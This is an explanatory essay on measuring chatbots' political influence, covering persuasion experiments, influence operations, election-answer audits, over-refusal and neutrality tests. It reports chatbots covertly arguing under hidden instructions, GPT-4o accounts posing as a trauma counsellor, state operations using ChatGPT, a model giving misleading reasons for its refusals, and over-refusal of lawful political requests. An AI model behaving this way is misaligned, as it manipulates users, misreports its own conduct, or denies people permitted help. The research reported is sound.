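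Raters from opposing sides can help assess the claims that remain. Suppose supporters of the tax mark 20 claims out of 100 as false, opponents mark 25, and 12 appear on both lists. The assessor reports those 12 as false and the 21 marked by only one side as disputed. Neither side can then get the other's arguments counted as false on its own, but a rater can keep a false claim off the list by refusing to admit it is false. Including some claims with known answers, such as the closing date, would help identify raters who do this. The election study in three countries used politically balanced groups in a similar way.

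Another safeguard is to name, before the test, the documents that will be used to check claims. For example, the official notice settles the closing date, and the council's published budget settles what the council has forecast. Anyone can then repeat the grading. Costello and colleagues instead used an AI system that searched the live web. This method can handle thousands of unexpected claims, but the system chooses the sources. Choosing documents can be political too, especially if the assessor is part of the government that wrote them. Each campaign should be able to nominate sources, and where good sources conflict, the assessor should record the claim as disputed.

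Publishing error rates for both sides makes bias easier to notice but doesn't show what causes it. The ordinary GPT-4o made false claims 22.8% of the time when promoting conspiracy theories and 4.5% when arguing against them. That gap is unsurprising, because nearly all the theories were false. A similar gap between arguments for and against a tax could come from the model, from the grader, or from one side having fewer true facts to use. The assessor needs to check individual claims to find out which.

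Checking a model's claims against its cited sources and its other answers requires the least knowledge of the truth. If a chatbot cites the council's budget for a figure of €2 million and the budget gives €1 million, the assessor can record an error without knowing what the tax will really raise. The assessor can also ask a neutral question about revenue, then compare the answer with what the chatbot tells Ana and Ben. If the figures for the same thing differ, at least one is wrong. These checks would probably catch many false claims, because GPT-4o made far fewer of them when instructed to be accurate, so it must often have been able to distinguish which claims were doubtful. But a model that consistently relied on one bad source would pass.

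An assessor can combine these methods by selecting the checkable claims, grading them against the named documents, giving the unclear ones to raters with opposing views, and publishing, for each side, what share of the claims is false and what share is disputed.

Critics of fact-checking would still object that someone chooses which claims are checkable and which documents are good, and those choices can favour one side even if every verdict is correct. Experts also change their minds. In early 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, but it stopped that May. An automated grader that searches the web would have reproduced its sources' mistaken confidence, and raters from opposing sides would not have helped if they had trusted the same experts.

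But these disputes are much rarer for a closing date than for the origin of a virus, and a mistaken measurement does less damage than a removal. If the assessor publishes the claims, sources and verdicts, others can see and correct errors. Comparisons over time are also more reliable than single figures. A grader who is too harsh on opponents of the tax will probably be too harsh both before and after a provider updates its chatbot, so a large fall in the error rate for their side is still evidence of a real change.

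This reply is convincing for a duty to measure errors on settled facts, but it fails if a regulator uses the same verdicts to order a general reduction in "misinformation", because such an order would encourage over-removal.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, needs a different test, since an assessor who graded omissions claim by claim would have to decide which facts matter most. Testing what people know after the conversation is simpler. Beforehand, the assessor picks a few factual questions with help from both campaigns, such as who has to pay the tax, how much it is and when voting closes. If Ana reads ten true statements in favour of the tax and comes away more convinced, wrongly, that her second home is exempt, the chatbot has misled her. The assessor can record that without objecting to any of the chatbot's statements or to how Ana plans to vote.

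## Estimating the effect in ordinary use

Paid experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, so they can't show how often one would happen in ordinary use. A chatbot that can move an attentive volunteer 13 points on housing policy has no effect on the housing views of someone who only asks it for recipes. Experiments could also underestimate the effect, because people may trust a familiar assistant more than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and the familiar assistant can repeat its arguments for weeks.

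### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both possibilities by building their own chatbot service. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. The service had the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and people could import the preferences stored by their normal chatbot. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks on it, such as planning trips, to get them used to it.

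The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

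Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers picked basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because it fits into many everyday conversations.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to see a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations.

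| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

On a 100-point scale, the overt conversation's effect would be about 12 points, close to the results of earlier experiments. Basic income therefore doesn't seem to be a topic on which it is unusually hard to change people's minds, so the choice of topic doesn't explain why the covert effect was small.

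The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the experiment is much better evidence that the effect isn't large than that it exists. The researchers had predicted its direction, and it passed the one-sided test they had planned, but the usual margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.069. For the $1,500 payment, the margin runs from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the right one.

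### Including the people it never reached

The 0.034 figure is an *intention-to-treat* estimate. It compares everyone the researchers assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned, with everyone they didn't. Leaving out that 40% would make the comparison unreliable, because participants who saw a mention had usually been discussing money or work, and they may already think differently about basic income from people who ask for recipes. Random assignment makes the whole groups alike, but not the parts of each group that chose a particular subject.

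This is also the figure a regulator needs, because it estimates what would happen across all of a provider's users if the provider added such an instruction.

To estimate the effect on people who encountered the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by the difference in exposure. The instruction increased exposure by 51 percentage points, measured as the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side. Dividing by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. This assumes that the instruction changed views only through those conversations, so mentions that didn't argue that side must have had no effect.

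Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference between covert and overt persuasion. Even people who encountered the covert argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but moved no further.

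Forgetting probably explains some of the rest. The overt group gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last mention weeks earlier. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive.

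### Does covert persuasion have to fail?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. They also conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. The first conclusion is well supported for the kind of persuasion they tested, but the second goes further than their evidence.

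Their own pilot study is the best reason for doubt. During the first weeks, they gave some participants a chatbot that secretly defended social media's effects on mental health and gave others a balanced one, then paid both groups to discuss social media. The slanted chatbot moved people's views by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the later covert campaign. The difference was smaller three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. So covert persuasion can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the topic, as Ben would be if he asked about the tax on second homes.

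People rarely ask language models about elections or how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. About 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' own service concerned the midterm elections.

The choice of topic probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it usually would be. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. People also hold firmer views on those two issues. A provider could try to compensate by slanting its answers left or right on every subject, but nobody has tested how such small effects would add up. A slant across many subjects would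 also be easier for outsiders to detect.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so they may have used the chatbot more than they otherwise would. They also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. Compared with all registered voters in the three states, they were more likely to be Democrats and to have voted in recent elections.

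A determined provider could do more than the researchers did. It could train a model to persuade, or have it raise the topic more often and argue harder. xAI's Grok, for example, brought up a political claim in unrelated conversations. Every provider also controls its own home page and could use it to prompt users to discuss the topic. The news digest and suggested topics nearly doubled exposure in three weeks.

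The evidence on whether customers would object is mixed. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payment may have kept some of them participating.

Overt persuasion is easier to notice than hidden persuasion, but not always easier to regulate. A chatbot that argues openly for a tax is doing what free-expression law protects most strongly. Regulators would have a better case against a hidden instruction to persuade, because users can't take account of a purpose they don't know about.

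The experiment also shows that matching instructions can produce unequal treatment. The researchers wrote the instructions for and against basic income from one template and adjusted it until the models raised the topic about equally often under both in tests. In live use, people assigned to the argument in favour had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to the argument against. The models also tended to concede the policy's benefits before criticising it. Applying the reversal test only to the instruction would have missed these differences.

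A small average effect can decide a close vote. Suppose 10,000 people vote on the tax, and all of them use the same chatbot, which has a hidden bias against it. In the experiment the chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, so the 1-point shift applies only to the tax's supporters. If they are half the voters, about 50 people change sides, which would turn a 5,040 to 4,960 victory for the tax into a narrow defeat. However, the shift could easily be zero, and no single chatbot is used by every voter.

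### A simple estimate

An assessor can make a rough estimate of a chatbot's effect on a whole population by multiplying three numbers:

average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect retained

Suppose a persuasive conversation shifts people's opinions by 13 points and 14% of that shift lasts. If 2% of people have such a conversation, the average opinion moves by 0.02 × 13 × 0.14 ≈ 0.04 points. If half of them do, it moves by about 0.9 points.

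| Share of people reached | Average shift straight after | Average shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 points | 0.04 points |
| 8% | 1.0 points | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 0.9 points |

The middle row uses the share of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. It is a worst case because it assumes that all those chatbots argued for the same side as persuasively as possible.

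The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured both the immediate effect and the share of it that lasted. Given the margin of error, that share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The share of people reached is an assumption. The estimate also assumes that people at home respond as paid volunteers do, that each person has one such conversation, and that nobody hears the other side.

The eight-week experiment can be used to check the formula. The covert argument reached about 51% of people, and an overt conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations. Multiplying these gives a predicted shift of 0.18 standard deviations before any forgetting, more than five times the shift Velez and colleagues found. An assessor who knew the exact reach but took the immediate effect from a persuasion experiment could still be badly wrong, so the immediate effect has to come from the kind of conversation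 people really have.

A better estimate of reach would help most, because reach could plausibly be 2% or 50%, while the leading models differ much less in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

Providers' figures on reach can mislead because they count conversations rather than people. If 0.5% of conversations concern elections and these are spread randomly, someone who has 100 conversations has about a 40% chance of having at least one about elections. If a few politically keen users account for most of these conversations, the share of people reached is far lower. Politically keen users also tend to have the firmest opinions, so they may be the hardest to persuade.

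The result is a change in opinion, which may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the effects of conversations on people's attitudes and on actions such as signing a petition, and found the two effects uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but, in one of the experiments, the worst way to change what they did. So an assessor can't convert 0.9 points into votes, and a conversation that barely changes anyone's opinion of the tax might still get more of its supporters to vote.

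### What happened in real campaigns

If chatbots persuade as well outside the laboratory as inside it, campaigns should be benefiting by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of this benefit in the American midterm elections and found none.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

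This is weak evidence about persuasion by chatbots. People can't question or argue with an AI-generated advertisement the way they can with a chatbot. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

A few campaigns had chatbots text with voters, which is a closer test. In one, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved 13 points, the average across all targeted voters would rise by only 0.2 points, and that gain would shrink to 0.03 points some months later.

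A few hundred people out of 100,000 were therefore willing to engage for at least four times as long as the typical conversation in the laboratory. That could be worthwhile if the messages cost almost nothing. But the campaign's figures don't show how many voters reply when a human volunteer sends the text, or how the people who replied eventually voted, and an assessor would need to know both to judge the chatbot.

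### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have strong motives and few scruples, so their campaigns might show what AI can do when nobody is following research ethics. OpenAI publishes reports on operations it has caught that used ChatGPT, and rates each operation from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, based on how far it spreads beyond its own accounts.

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating |
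|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower |
| June 2026 | Two campaigns, including Chinese accounts opposing US data centres | 1 and 2 |
| August 2026 | A fake think tank with Russian links | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | 2 |
| October 2026 | Articles by fake Iranian journalists | 4 |
| October 2026 | A Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

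Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) describes the earliest group as having little impact. Tadepalli cites that group as evidence that such operations are "*hilariously* ineffective", but omits the much higher ratings that OpenAI had published a month earlier in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The Russian operation ran a research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operation recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

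In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

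The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone noticed them.

These two operations reached people by getting into real news outlets. None of the reported activity resembles the long conversations in persuasion experiments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for their superiors, and that OpenAI usually didn't see them creating campaign material with it. OpenAI thought the operations closely resembled those from before AI. The high ratings therefore show that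 operations using AI can reach people, but they aren't evidence that a chatbot persuaded anyone.

Reports like these have other limits as evidence:

- **Reach isn't belief.** A forged document can get a high rating because newspapers debunk it, and there is no control group to show whether readers changed their minds.
- **The operators exaggerate.** The Russian group took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against accepting its claims of success.
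- **OpenAI sees only what it catches on its own service.** It can't see operations that run a freely available model on their own computers, and the best-hidden operations may be missing altogether.
- **Nobody knows what AI added.** A human editor could have polished the Iranian articles, though perhaps more slowly.

OpenAI also has its own interests here, because the Chinese accounts in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) opposed data centres, which the company needs. The report found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and CyberScoop points out that the report doesn't blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. This restraint matters for free expression, because a company or government could otherwise use a few hundred fake accounts to discredit thousands of real objectors.

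The rating can also mislead in the other direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* calls the fake think tank's reach modest and says most of its posts got few views, although the think tank appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of finding a real audience.

### Will the barriers last?

The sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting someone's attention. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their views very strongly, and that they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

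In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes deception, relationship-building and mass campaigns. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The experiments suggest the top of that range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world. This judgement rests on a general impression, and Linch describes the uncertainty as moderate.

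The same review includes a counterexample, in which a model did better in the world than in a test. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments like those on an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and these reached about the 98th percentile of users. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

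The two rankings measure different things, since contractors judged the quality of the arguments while forum users said whether their minds had changed. But the comparison suggests that ethical limits may lead researchers to underestimate what a dishonest operator could achieve. It is consistent with Simon's point about attention, because people on that forum had asked for counterarguments.

People who expect the barriers to fall think attention will stop being scarce. If Ben talks to the same assistant all day about work, family and money, it will have far more chances to mention the tax. Repetition might also keep the effect from fading. Both the share reached and the share retained in the estimate would then rise.

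The eight-week experiment offers little support for this so far. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than people who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. But participants had used the chatbot for only about three months by the end, and some people may rely on one assistant for years.

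*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, Forethought, 2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, while repeating that effects outside the laboratory have been small. Linch worries less about AI winning a single argument than about abilities such as sustaining relationships and building movements. Experiments with one short conversation barely test those abilities, so they can neither confirm nor rule out the danger.

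Assistants that act for their users could also persuade without debate. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A capable AI could be extremely good at finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever controls the AI, and it wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

For example, an assistant that manages Ana's finances could tell her, correctly and without being asked, that the tax would cost her €900 a year. This is useful to know, and she would learn it without a 14-minute conversation about housing policy. But if the provider sent such messages to people who would lose money and not to those who would gain cheaper housing, it could influence the vote using only true statements. An assessor could detect this by checking who receives the messages, without deciding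 whether the tax is a good idea.

The sceptics have better evidence about present effects, though little of it concerns assistants like that one. Whether their conclusion stays true depends largely on how many users discuss votes with an assistant, which providers can measure. Anthropic's figures came from a privacy-preserving analysis of 250,000 conversations, so a provider can publish totals without revealing what any particular user said. Before each vote, providers could report the share of users who discussed it, how long those conversations usually lasted, and how often the assistant raised the subject first. If the share who discuss a local vote rose from 2% to 20%, the estimated effect would rise tenfold even if the model were no more persuasive, and an assessor would have good reason to repeat the field experiment.

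## Auditing chatbots in use for slant, error and refused opinions

A chatbot can damage public reasoning even when no one is using it to persuade. It might give Ana the wrong closing date, explain one side of the tax better because that side has clearer websites, or refuse to help Ben write to the council. Outsiders can find these problems by questioning chatbots already in use and grading the answers.

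### How an outside audit works

Suppose an assessor wants to audit the chatbots that people in the town use before the vote.

1. **Choose the questions.** They should resemble what people really ask, including how to vote, what the tax would cost, and requests for help with a leaflet. For three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics.
2. **Write mirrored versions.** For the reversal test, "Write a letter supporting the tax" gets a twin that opposes it.
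3. **Repeat them.** A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the assessor asks it several times, in each language the town speaks, from different accounts and on different dates.
4. **Grade blind.** Two graders mark each answer separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote it.
5. **Publish the prompts, answers and grading rules.** Companies could tune their chatbots to published prompts, so the assessor keeps some back for the next round.

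AlgorithmWatch sent the companies its findings on the first two elections, then checked the chatbots' answers again for the third election, three weeks later. Microsoft's answers had changed, but Google's and OpenAI's had not.

Audits need more answers than people tend to expect. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) graded 2,400 answers about American elections, 400 from each of six models, across ten states. If 14% of one model's 400 answers are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If those answers are spread evenly across the states, each state has 40, and the margin for each state is about 11 points. Voting rules differ by state and often by county, as ISD points out, so local errors are the most likely, and they are also the hardest to measure.

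### Interface, wording and language

Many researchers send questions through a developer interface, which is faster than typing them into a website. But the public version of a chatbot adds standing instructions, web search and sometimes a separate filter. The Los Angeles Times article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes a test that year in which election officials and other experts rated half of the answers inaccurate, and warns that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites.

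The same issue came up over a test, reported by McQue, that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had run on seven chatbots. The questions covered voting logistics, and 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but only asking the same questions again could confirm that.

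Researchers at MIT also found that the wording of a prompt can steer a model's answers. During the 2024 American campaign, they put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected over 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Later work at MIT suggests that answers can also vary from one user to another, but the researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). An audit that uses one new account may therefore miss what a regular user sees.

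A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered one, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that the study found Chinese state media in training data. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots, so this may be an unintended slant.

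### Wrong answers about voting

Several audits before the 2026 midterm elections produced error rates that look inconsistent. They mostly measured different things.

| Audit | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | 14% wrong or outdated |
| Study reported by Nix, September | Voting information | Nearly a third incomplete or outdated |
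| Forum AI, May | Answers on election news | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| Washington Post, October | Voter guides for addresses in every county | 48% failed to give the congressional district |

In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) counts incomplete answers against the chatbots, a stricter standard. The *Washington Post* set the hardest task, which was to write voter guides. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed over 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

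An audit should report each kind of fault separately. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure combines invented facts with debatable choices of source. The share with a factual error, 36%, is easier to interpret and check.

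Providers have tried to fix these errors by connecting chatbots to reliable records. OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors. A link to the official website would at least let voters check an answer, but the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's site less than half the time.

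### A chatbot can look accurate by refusing

The simplest way for a chatbot to avoid wrong answers is to answer fewer questions. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions about a tax and gets 10 wrong, while another refuses 80 and gets 1 of the remaining 20 wrong. The second has a lower error rate, 5% rather than 10%, but it gives only 19 correct answers, while the first gives 90.

*Over-refusal* means refusing a lawful request that a chatbot could have answered. It is itself an epistemic harm, because people form well-founded beliefs partly by hearing and trying out arguments, including bad ones. If a chatbot helps Ana write to the council but refuses to help Ben, it also favours one side. A refusal usually does less damage than a wrong closing date, since Ben knows he has been refused and can look elsewhere. That is a reason to count refusals separately from errors, but not to leave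 them out of the audit.

The trade-off between refusing questions and repeating false claims appears in figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. The 2024 figure amounts to about 26% of the prompts they answered. At that rate, answering every prompt would have raised the total from 18% to 26%, so the drop in refusals could explain nearly half the increase.

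Some auditors treat refusal as the desired outcome. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how often chatbots blocked questions about the 2024 European and American elections. For the largest test, they wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask and put each one to Microsoft's Copilot twice in each of ten languages, making 2,000 queries. Microsoft had added a layer on top of the model that could replace an answer with a refusal.

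Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English and 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. In a separate test across five languages that changed only the keywords, the rate was 72% with European terms and 91% with American ones. When the researchers repeated part of the work three months later, the English rate had dropped from 90% to 30%, and Microsoft had not explained the change. Google's Gemini blocked nearly all the questions, while ChatGPT blocked almost none.

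Stanusch and colleagues say the safeguard performed best in English, and they want strict, consistent blocking on critical topics unless companies find other effective safeguards. Their concern about errors is reasonable, since ChatGPT wrongly told them that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. But their main measure counts a blocked question as a success even if the chatbot would have answered it correctly, so it can't show whether English or Greek speakers were better off. The case for blocking has also weakened as chatbots have improved. Yamil Velez, who ran the eight-week persuasion experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead of a chatbot, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

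In a study for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) scored eight models and their companies on 27 questions about policies, openness and behaviour. They also sent each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Grok 4 came first with 65.2% of the possible points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last with 21.9%.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to what users can get a chatbot to say, because the prompts account for only 16 of the 66 points. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third overall but seventh on the prompts, while Mistral's model ranked sixth overall but tied for second on the prompts. The think tank also scored company policies because a company without a firm policy can change a model's behaviour at any time. That is a fair reason to include policies, but readers need to see the prompt results as well as the overall ones.

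Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that outright refusals had become rare in most models since their 2024 study. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. A few models argued against the position the user had asked them to support. An audit that searches only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count those responses as normal answers.

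### Criticising some governments but not others

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, is the most detailed recent audit of refusals. Researchers tested ten models in March 2026 with requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers made seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions in each place, repeated each one five times, and received 13,524 responses.

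Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, but the rates differed widely among the models.

| Model | Refused: permissive places | Refused: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
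| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused, it sometimes cited a rule against criticising any political leader, but its other answers show it did not follow that rule. A model's explanation of its own refusal is therefore poor evidence of the cause and can mislead the user.

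The grading was unusually good. An automated classifier labelled the responses, and its labels matched the verdict of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390. Two reviewers labelled each response in the sample without seeing the classifier's label or each other's. Vague answers that avoided the task counted as refusals.

The cause is less certain. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned in training that anything connected with China is sensitive. When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, but also less likely to recommend protesting against them, often because of the danger to the protester.

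That danger is real, and it is the best defence for refusing to write a flyer for a protest in Saudi Arabia, but a chatbot can warn the user and still write the flyer. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where criticising a foreign king is lawful, so refusals in effect applied other countries' restrictions there.

The Oversight Board tested only ten places, only in English, and through developer interfaces with the optional safety filters turned off. News reports described the results as chatbot behaviour, but someone using the Claude or Gemini app might have seen more or fewer refusals.

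### Three meanings of "neutral"

Two companies published their own tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair requesting the same task from opposing political sides. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

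Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which invites suspicion, but it repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and reported broadly similar results. It also released the prompts so that others could run the test, and has used the test on later models. The larger limitation is that the topics came from American politics, and a model can be even-handed between Democrats and Republicans but very uneven elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of Anthropic's prompts but 59% of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive governments.

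OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for five faults: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and more when the wording was emotional. Strongly liberal wording had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's live answers showed political bias. But most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in a hundred is political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased under the same estimate.

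Forum AI's experts were less favourable in May 2026. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, these leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The results don't necessarily conflict, because the companies and Forum AI were using the word "neutral" in different ways. It can mean at least three things:

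- **Equal treatment:** Ana and Ben get equally good help with their letters.
- **Balance of views:** each answer gives both sides a fair hearing.
- **Match with evidence:** the answer follows the best evidence, even if this favours one side.

Suppose nine out of ten good studies find that such taxes barely affect rents. If Ana asks whether rents will fall, an answer that gives each side half the space is balanced but misleading. A grader looking for balance would mark an answer that matches the evidence as slanted. A chatbot that refuses to write either letter would treat Ana and Ben equally but help neither.

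An assessor can test for equal treatment when users ask for help with an argument, for agreement with the evidence when they ask factual questions, and for balance when they ask questions of value, such as whether a tax is fair. Some answers remain hard to grade because nobody can check their emphasis against a record. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, define communication bias as the systematic favouring of some perspectives, and note that it can occur in claims that are neither true nor false.

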